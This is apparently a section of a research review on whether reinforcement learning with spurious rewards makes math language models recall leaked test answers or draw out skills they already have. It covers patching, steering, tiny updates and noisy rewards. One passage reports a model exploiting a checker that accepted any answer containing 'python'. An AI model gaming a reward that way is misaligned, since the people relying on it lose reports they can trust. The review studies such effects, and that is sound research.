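In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues looked for recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the model before and after training with wrong-label rewards. They believe this training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

They began with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens, and the model gives them probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, each based on the question and the earlier tokens. The perplexity of the answer is

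$$\mathrm{PPL} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}.$$

For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is $1/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.125} = 4$, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. If the model gives every token a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1.

On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell over 150 training steps, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, the team's clean test, perplexity stayed high. The team interprets the pattern on MATH-500 as a shortcut from the question to a memorized answer that weakens the model's general grasp of the text.

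The rise in question perplexity isn't specific to leaked data, since it also occurred in the two models that showed no sign of memorization. This training rewards only answers, so the model can easily get worse at predicting questions. The fall in answer perplexity is more informative, but a model that had become better at solving the problems would also give their correct answers a higher probability. LiveMathBench is a weak control for this improvement because the trained model solves only 21% of it. A model is unlikely to favour the correct answer to a problem it can't solve, so a difference between the two tests could reflect the model's ability as well as leakage.

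### Swapping and resetting layers

Qwen2.5-Math-7B passes each token through 28 layers. Every layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activations separately. Researchers think MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge.

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a network into another and observing how the output changes. If copying a layer's activations from a successful run makes a failing run succeed, that layer carries something the success depends on. Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer. Copying MLP activations recovered much more accuracy than copying attention activations. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

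The team concludes that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of memorized answers and that later layers adapt to this signal. But recovery was also high in earlier layers, so patching alone doesn't single out these three. The team also relied on other evidence, including a simple classifier that separated leaked questions from others best when it used activations from layer 20. Qwen3-8B didn't show the same patching pattern, although it can also complete test questions from their openings. The paper describes the patching method inconsistently, in one place as swapping activations between models and elsewhere as swapping them between leaked and other questions.

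A more serious problem is that the team counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of the conclusion, because a model that had begun to use an existing skill would also turn wrong answers into right ones. The team compares these questions with ones the model got right both times, so the classifier may be separating harder questions from easier ones. The label has some independent support, since the model also became much better at completing these MATH-500 questions from partial text. That makes recall likely for some of them, but not for all.

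Yan and colleagues next put the original MLP weights back into selected layers of the trained model and tested it on the questions they had labelled as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500, "leaked" questions, % | Minerva Math, "leaked" questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78 | 50 |
| Trained | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Trained, layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500, and the team takes this as evidence that these layers matter most. However, the team reset only two layers in the comparison case. Per layer, the loss on MATH-500 was 4 points for layers 18 to 20 and 3 points for the comparison layers. On Minerva Math, it was 5.3 and 5 points. Resetting three layers elsewhere would be a better comparison.

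It is also odd that the untrained model scores 78% on questions chosen because it got them wrong. A different sampling set-up could explain this, but the score still means that many of these questions weren't new successes. All the scores are even numbers, as they would be with 50 questions. If so, 12 points is six questions. The effect was larger in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the same reset lowered accuracy on 38 questions from 39.5% to 2.6%, or from 15 correct answers to 1.

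The Minerva Math results are hard to explain if the mechanism is specific to leaked answers. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each Minerva Math question, it could complete only 0.4% of the questions, so there is almost no sign that it memorized them. Yet the reset lowered the model's score on Minerva Math even more than on MATH-500. Either Minerva Math leaked in a way that the partial-question test misses, or these layers also do something more general, such as producing an answer in the expected form.

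One example shows how hard it is to tell recall from calculation. The question states that the solution to −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 has the form a < x < b and asks for a + b, which is 4. In one attempt, the model wrote a program that didn't add 1 to the upper limit, so it answered −1 + 4 = 3. The team estimated which tokens each layer was promoting and found that the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 were still promoting the correct answer, 4. The team interprets this as a stored answer that didn't reach the output. But a model good at simple inequalities could also have worked out the 4 internally, despite the mistake in its code.

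### Turning neurons up and down

Yan and colleagues also changed the activity of individual neurons in the MLPs. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which makes some tokens more probable and others less, and an activation $k_i$ that controls how strongly it contributes. In each layer the team chose the ten neurons with the highest score

$$s_i = |k_i|\,(1 + \lambda\, o_i),$$

where $o_i$ is the share of the correct answer's tokens that are among the ten tokens neuron $i$ promotes most, and $\lambda$ sets how much this overlap counts. The team then multiplied the activations of these neurons by a factor between 0 and 3.

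On the benchmarks that the team considers leaked, suppressing the chosen neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Neither change had a consistent effect on the clean benchmark. This is causal evidence that the neurons affect the answers, but it is hard to interpret because the score used to choose them depends on the correct answer. Amplifying them may push the model directly towards that answer, whether or not the model had memorized it. Choosing neurons that promote a plausible wrong answer would be a useful control.

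The effects are also small. The team's scores range from 32.5% to 57.5% across all 28 layers and the different factors. Every score is a multiple of 2.5 points, which is what a 40-question test would produce.

A more selective version of the experiment gives the strongest evidence for recall. The team trained a detector on activations at layer 19 and halved the activity of 50 neurons only when the detector flagged a question. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention made 19 of those 128 answers wrong again. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, none of the 100 from LiveMathBench, and 3 of 200 from two other recent tests.

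The detector clearly responds to something distinctive about these MATH-500 questions, which could be memorization or just their style and difficulty. The other 109 answers stayed correct, so the experiment ties only about 15% of the new successes to these neurons, though a stronger intervention might have affected more. Suppressing 50 random neurons on the same questions would show how many of the 19 losses to expect from suppressing any 50 neurons.

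Yan and colleagues read the small improvement on LiveMathBench as elicitation, so they don't attribute every gain to recall. The same questions improved under every reward, but this is weak evidence for elicitation because leaked questions would tend to do so too. Still, it is plausible, as they suggest, that the same model, after the same training, could recall answers on one benchmark and make better use of its skills on another.

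### Steering the untrained model

If training only makes a model use what it already has, it should be possible to get a similar improvement without changing the model's weights. Activation steering tests this by adding a fixed vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at some layer while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning with correct rewards to train one vector for each layer. That is 28 vectors of 3,584 numbers each, or about 100,000 numbers, compared with roughly 7 billion weights. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

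| Set-up | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampled at temperature 1 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Steering vectors, temperature 1 | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full training, temperature 1 | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors recover nearly all of the gain from full training in both models. The same vectors apply to every question, so they can hardly contain answers to particular questions. They must mostly change how the network uses what its weights already store.

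Some of that change is very simple. When the team trained a vector for the last layer alone, it mainly made Qwen more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any vector, raised the untrained model's average score by 10 to 11 points. With "To" added and the most probable token taken at each step, the untrained model would score about 35%, closing roughly 70% of the gap between its sampled score and the fully trained model's. The vector for the second-to-last layer also made the symbols that begin a Python comment more likely, which fits the rise in code that Shao and colleagues saw.

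The vectors often work on related models too. Vectors trained on the Llama base model gave the Instruct version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. There are exceptions, such as the vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering to study what "thinking models" have that their base models lack. Thinking models are trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model produce it. The base model then wrote the answers, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determined which vector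 to add.

For four Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning, this combination recovered an average of about 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model across three mathematics tests, while steering only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. With the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the thinking model's 97.2%. On MATH-500, it rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, well short of the thinking model's 95.8%.

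The team also tested whether the particular vectors mattered. In two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the kind of reasoning at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the models perform worse than they did without steering.

The method recovered far less for four models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues give the average as 11%, though their individual results average about 8.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use the reasoning it already has, while learning from another model's solutions also adds new kinds of reasoning. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding that DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead after they briefly trained every model. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may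 instead simply be worse at capturing the effects of training on another model's solutions.

The 76% also depends on the thinking model, which has to run throughout to indicate when to steer and in which direction, and the team trained the vectors to imitate its next tokens. The figure therefore doesn't measure what the base model could do alone. Knowing when to check a result may be a large part of solving a hard problem, so if reinforcement learning taught the model when to check, it taught something useful, even if the base model could already check a result.

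*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a direction in a base model's activations that is related to backtracking, or going back to reconsider earlier work. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's did not. The base model already represented something related to backtracking, but only the trained model used it for that purpose. Finding a representation in a base model therefore doesn't prove that the model has the matching ability.

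Other experiments suggest that steering mostly helps a model start reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening a single internal feature at the first generated token made models reason step by step, even when the prompt told them not to. It helped little when they were already reasoning this way. Steering also works outside language. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that it recovered 90.0 to 96.3% of the gain from reinforcement learning in six image generators.

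Steering is good evidence that much of the gain from correct rewards doesn't require new knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about leakage, because a vector that makes a model reason could also make it recall leaked answers. Venhoff and colleagues tested only on GSM8K and questions from MATH, and much of MATH-500 leaked into Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Sinii and colleagues also tested on AIME 2025, which is too recent to have leaked. Their vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it from 3.3% to 17.8%, or from one correct answer to about five out of 30. Some of the improvement therefore probably extends to new questions, though the sample is tiny.

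Both teams studied training with correct rewards, so repeating the experiment with spurious rewards would be more relevant to the dispute. Researchers could calculate the average difference in activations between a model trained with random rewards and its base model, then add it to the base model as a steering vector. If performance improved only on the MATH-500 questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete from their openings, that would suggest recall. A similar gain on new questions of the same difficulty would mean that random rewards had brought out a habit or skill that generalizes.

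## Telling an activated ability from a newly learned one

If training only activates an ability the model already has, the change should need very little information. Several groups have measured how little is enough, and steering vectors of about 100,000 numbers can match most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Others have varied what a model learned before reinforcement learning and compared how it responded to that training.

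### Gains that fit in a few bytes

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning only a small random subset of a pretrained model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model with billions. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed, across tasks, model sizes and model families.

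Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the directions in which $W$ has the largest effect. The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which all the weight matrices can share. With 13 numbers at two bytes each, the update takes 26 bytes. After GRPO with correct rewards on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120.

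Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. A list of answers to 500 test questions, at 10 bits each, would need 5,000 bits, and a method for reading a word problem and doing the arithmetic would need far more. Training therefore can't have added either one, so whatever the model uses to solve the problems must already be in the frozen weights. The update can only change how the model uses it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update mainly changes style, for example by making the model write longer solutions.

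As with steering vectors, a small update doesn't rule out recall. If the frozen weights contain answers to test questions, an update that makes the model retrieve them could be just as small as one that makes it reason for longer. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may respond so well to tiny updates because it saw similar examples in pretraining. Training fewer than five parameters barely improved Llama, which generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen. But comparing the two models can't show whether Qwen's advantage comes from competence or leakage.

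Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions worked much worse with such small updates, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail in the written solutions. The model has to imitate the wording as well as the method, whereas the reward gives it at most one bit per rollout. Their GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four rollouts for each and three passes, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

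The team also trained on harder problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH-500:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500, % | Six-test average, % | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500, % | Six-test average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 40.3 | 63.6 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 50.1 | not reported | not reported |
| 196 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 52.8 |
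| All (7.6 billion) | 78.2 | 55.2 | 80.2 | 59.5 |

With an update of only 196 parameters, the Instruct model got 87% of the average gain from full training, but the mathematics model got only 29%. If the size of the update needed depended only on mathematical competence, the mathematics model should have needed the smaller update. It may have needed a larger one because it hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

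The starting scores are again a problem. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from an earlier study that trained base models, and 64.6% matches the score Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the Qwen2.5-7B *base* model. Mingqi Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% for the Instruct version with a chat template. Compared with that score, training 13 parameters (26 bytes) added about 2 points on MATH-500, not 10. Morris and colleagues also give two starting scores for GSM8K, 76% and 88.2%, so the gain there could be 15 points or about 3, and a 3-point gain from so few parameters would be much less surprising.

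### Measuring information in bits

The number of trained parameters is a crude measure of information, because training may use a parameter's full range or barely move it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure in bits for supervised training:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big].$$

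Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on the label of example $i$ just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss on new examples after training. The sum therefore measures how much worse the model's predictions were during training than after it.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 3 bits per example and end at 0.5. The first model's loss falls to 0.5 after a single example and stays there, so its excess description length is 2.5 bits, however many examples follow. The second model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, averaging 1.25 bits above the final loss, so its excess description length is about 1,250 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already.

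One example can be enough if the model only has to choose between things it can already do. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". A labelled example shows the model which type of answer the task requires. If a model were choosing among 1,024 rules and each gave a different answer to some question, the correct answer would identify the rule and supply 10 bits of information. This could explain how one-shot RL improves answers to other questions, although the rule it identifies could be "retrieve the stored answer".

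Learning something new usually takes many examples. If a task has 100 separate concepts and each example covers a random one, a model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. In this simplified case, the information gained per example rises as the model nears full coverage and then falls. Learning the format also produces a burst of information early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

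*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, in many cases only a few bits from one example. Controlled experiments link the difference to what the model knew beforehand. But memorized test answers are also prior knowledge, so a low value could reflect either competence or leakage unless the new examples are free of leaked questions.

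The measure also doesn't apply directly to GRPO, where the model has no label to predict. Researchers could instead fine-tune the base model on a few correct answers to fresh questions and calculate the excess description length. If the value is low and accuracy rises sharply, the model probably had the ability before any reinforcement learning.

### Training with flipped rewards

Adding errors to the rewards is another way to reduce the information a model receives. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with no rewards flipped.

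With that many flips, the rewarded answers to a question are the correct ones 60% of the time and the wrong ones 40% of the time. The reward then carries far less information about which answers are correct. If $q$ is the share of flipped questions, each question supplies at most

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits about whether to trust its rewards. This is 1 bit with no flips and about 0.03 bits at $q = 0.4$. Over 10,000 questions that still adds up to about 290 bits, more than the 208 that fit in Morris and colleagues' smallest update. It is therefore plausible that a model with the right abilities could learn to use them from such poor rewards.

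Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were flipped, even though each question then supplied about 0.12 bits, four times as much as Qwen received. Both hypotheses predict a difference in this direction.

Noise tolerance doesn't prove that a model already had an ability either. Errors on different questions can partly cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found with majority votes, so with enough questions even a noisy reward could teach something new. Qwen started at only 4.82% in this experiment, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same untrained model, so most of the 67-point rise could come from learning to give answers in a form the grader accepts.

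When Lv and colleagues flipped 50% of the rewards, the rewards carried no information on average, and the model didn't learn. This is close to training on random rewards, but random rewards raised the same model's score by 16.7 points in Haoze Wu and colleagues' experiment. The algorithm may explain the difference, since Lv and colleagues used PPO and Haoze Wu and colleagues used a variant of GRPO. Either way, random rewards don't reliably help this model, even when it has a lot of room to improve.

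In other studies in the survey, reward errors reduced performance. In one on code generation, flipping the rewards of whole groups at rates up to 15% kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, but flipping 10% of individual rewards caused a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed number of passes with a penalty for drift and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

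Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as labels, much as Shao and colleagues had done. Accuracy across five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Pass@k also fell below the untrained model's for every $k$ above 1, a loss that pass@1 alone would not show. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, so an experiment on label noise may contain less noise than intended.

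A model can also learn to exploit an error in the checker, and the effect depends on what the model does to earn the reward. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. But Shao and colleagues had rewarded the same word and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, because that model already solved many problems by writing Python.

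Most of this evidence comes from one family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

### Giving Llama more mathematics

If pretraining explains why Qwen responds so well to reinforcement learning, changing what Llama learned beforehand should change how Llama responds to it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with mid-training in *OctoThinker*. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and correct rewards. It often began its answers with an answer box and then repeated itself up to the 4,096-token limit, and its scores barely improved. Qwen2.5-3B gradually wrote longer solutions and improved on all the main tests.

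The team then trained Llama models on 200 billion more tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion that included more solved problems. In the last phase they trained three versions, one on long solutions, one on short solutions and one on both. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on long solutions scored 25.8% on MATH-500, compared with 7.4% for the original Llama. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, so Llama's architecture was not what had limited its performance.

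The quality and amount of the extra data both mattered. In shorter experiments, reinforcement learning produced large gains after mid-training on one collection of mathematical web pages, but marginal gains after mid-training on another. In a longer run, checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored similarly before reinforcement learning, but the later one did better after it. Mao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with OLMo 2 checkpoints.

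However, mid-training may have leaked test material to the model as well as improved its ability. Some of the solved problems came from collections based on GSM8K and MATH, and MATH-500 is part of MATH. Zengzhi Wang and colleagues chose such collections because they led to better results after reinforcement learning than solved problems from ordinary web pages. The model could have learned how to solve this type of problem, or practised on close variants of the test questions. The long solutions also came from stronger models, so mid-training could have taught the model new ways of reasoning.

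The experiment used only correct rewards, so it doesn't show whether mid-training would make Llama respond to weak signals. Researchers could test this by training the original and modified Llama with random rewards, then testing both on new questions. This would take little extra work because the team has released the models.

### Controlling everything the model has seen

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided leakage in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on computer-generated word problems. A program creates quantities and the arithmetic that connects them, then turns them into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining and reinforcement learning use separate problems. An answer counts as correct only if every step is right, so lucky guesses don't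 inflate pass@k.

In the first experiment, the team trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO with correct rewards on problems of different lengths. On problems with up to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, so GRPO made the model more reliable without extending what it could solve. Running GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved before GRPO. The gains disappeared when the GRPO problems were too easy or too hard.

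The second experiment varied how much the model knew about a particular setting. Pretraining covered problems of all lengths in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning on both settings didn't produce good results in the second. At 1%, it did, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The correct solutions to the longer problems often had structures unlike those from the first setting, so the model wasn't simply reusing those solutions with new nouns.

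These results support a narrower version of the competence hypothesis, in which a model needs some of the basic skills before correct rewards can help but doesn't need to have solved the full task. Zhang and colleagues didn't train with random rewards, majority votes or a single question, so their experiment can't show whether these skills are enough for a weak signal to help.

The team also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute. Combining the two did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the longest problems. A little reinforcement learning was enough for problems just beyond the pretraining range, but much more of it helped on the longest ones. The models are very small and were trained on only one kind of problem, so the 1% threshold probably won't transfer to a general-purpose model.

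### Whether training goes beyond the base model

The gains that Zhang and colleagues found on long problems bear on an older dispute about training with correct rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

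Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each question on 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99\%$. After training, the model solves half of the questions on 90% of attempts and never solves the others, so its pass@1 is 45% and its pass@256 is 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

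Some of the base models' correct answers came from valid solutions rather than lucky guesses. The team read the correct responses to GSM8K questions that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such questions for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because an answer must pass a set of tests. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy helped only slightly, so less varied answers explain only part of the loss.

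Leakage could raise the base model's pass@k on some of these tests, since they include MATH-500 and AIME 2024. It is less likely to explain the result on Minerva Math, where Mingqi Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of memorization. Yue and colleagues offer less evidence that trained models use only solutions the base model could already write. They found that the base model had low perplexity on the trained model's responses, which means it could easily have written similar ones, but they measured this on only two AIME problems.

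Other studies report the opposite. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes ProRL, a method that trains for much longer, limits how far the model drifts from a reference point, and periodically resets that point. Its developers report solutions that they couldn't get by sampling the base model, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model did badly. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned to combine functions in ways that the base model couldn't handle.

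Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides tested different tasks. Pretraining usually covers standard mathematics and programming well, so a base model can find most solutions with enough attempts. Reinforcement learning has more to add on tasks that pretraining hardly covered.

A model can have a near-zero pass@k on a problem, though, even if it already has the skills to solve it. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. If errors on different steps are independent, it solves the whole problem on about 0.004% of attempts, and its pass@128 is about 0.5%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem on 36% of attempts and its pass@128 is almost 100%. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, even though the jump in pass@128 makes the ability look new.

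Whether to call this teaching or elicitation is partly a matter of definition. The model had shorter problems to learn from and a correct reward for solving them, which matters more to someone deciding whether to use a weak signal. With GRPO, the model would have learned almost nothing from the 20-step problems alone.

A stronger model can also supply abilities the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a pass@k well above its base model's at every value of $k$ they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find questions near or beyond the base model's limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models had higher pass@256 than their base models. The teacher introduced the new ways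 of reasoning, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can find them.

### Four versions of one model

None of these experiments varies competence and leakage independently and then applies a weak signal. Researchers could do this by taking one base model with public pretraining data and mid-training four versions of it: one on a skill, one on the test questions, one on both and one on neither. They could then run the same reinforcement learning with a weak signal on each version and see which ones improve.

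The researchers should choose a task that the base model rarely solves and for which a program can generate problems, such as word problems with invented operations. They would use the program to create an old test and a fresh test, then include the old test in mid-training for some versions of the model and keep the fresh test out of training for all of them. To add the skill, they would train on worked solutions to other problems until the model solves 30 to 50% of fresh questions. They would train the versions without the skill on the same amount of unrelated text.

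To add leakage, the researchers would repeat the old test questions with only their final answers, because worked solutions could teach the method. The versions without leakage would see other questions and answers from the same program, repeated equally often, so that all four versions get the same amount of practice. The questions should appear in a form unlike the test prompt, such as a data file. The model may then store answers it doesn't normally use, as Mingqi Wu and colleagues suspect Qwen did. The researchers could adjust the number of repetitions until the leak-only version starts with about the same score on the old test as the skill-only version.

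All four versions would need the same brief training in the answer format. The researchers would then check each version with pass@k on the fresh test and with the partial-question test on the old test. Next, they would train each version in three separate ways, using the same algorithm and settings: with random rewards, on one question, and with majority votes. A run with correct rewards would confirm that each version can improve at all. None of the training questions would come from either test.

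Let $G_{sl}$ be the average gain on the old test, where $s$ is 1 if the version has the skill and $l$ is 1 if it saw the test. The effect of skill alone is $G_{10} - G_{00}$, and that of leakage alone is $G_{01} - G_{00}$. The extra effect of having both is

$$G_{11} - G_{10} - G_{01} + G_{00}.$$

If random rewards added 1 point with neither skill nor leakage, 12 with skill only, 3 with leakage only and 20 with both, then skill alone would account for 11 points above the 1-point baseline, leakage alone for 2 and the combination for another 6. The fresh test would show whether the gains extend to questions that no version of the model has seen.

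| Result with a weak signal | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The skill-only version gains on both tests and the leak-only version on neither | Competence |
| The leak-only version gains on the old test only, and the skill-only version gains on neither | Leakage |
| The skill-only version gains on both tests and the leak-only version on the old test only | Both, with the sizes of the gains showing how much each contributes |
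| Only the version with both gains, and only on the old test | Recall that depends on having the skill |
| All four versions gain about equally | Answer format, the training algorithm or a low starting score |

The experiment would need many runs. If final scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error on the combined effect would be about 7 points with eight runs per version and about 3.5 with 32. The researchers should also repeat the mid-training at least three times for each version, since Mao and colleagues found large differences between neighbouring checkpoints of the same model. Using a model with 1 billion parameters or fewer would keep the computation manageable, though small models may memorize less and respond less to random rewards.

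Researchers could train a fifth version on the old test questions with only the numbers changed, to test for the narrow learning that Spiesberger and colleagues found. If this version improved on both tests but not on other kinds of problems, the weak signal would have activated a real but very narrow skill. Neither hypothesis in its simple form describes that case, which may be common in models trained on large amounts of web text.
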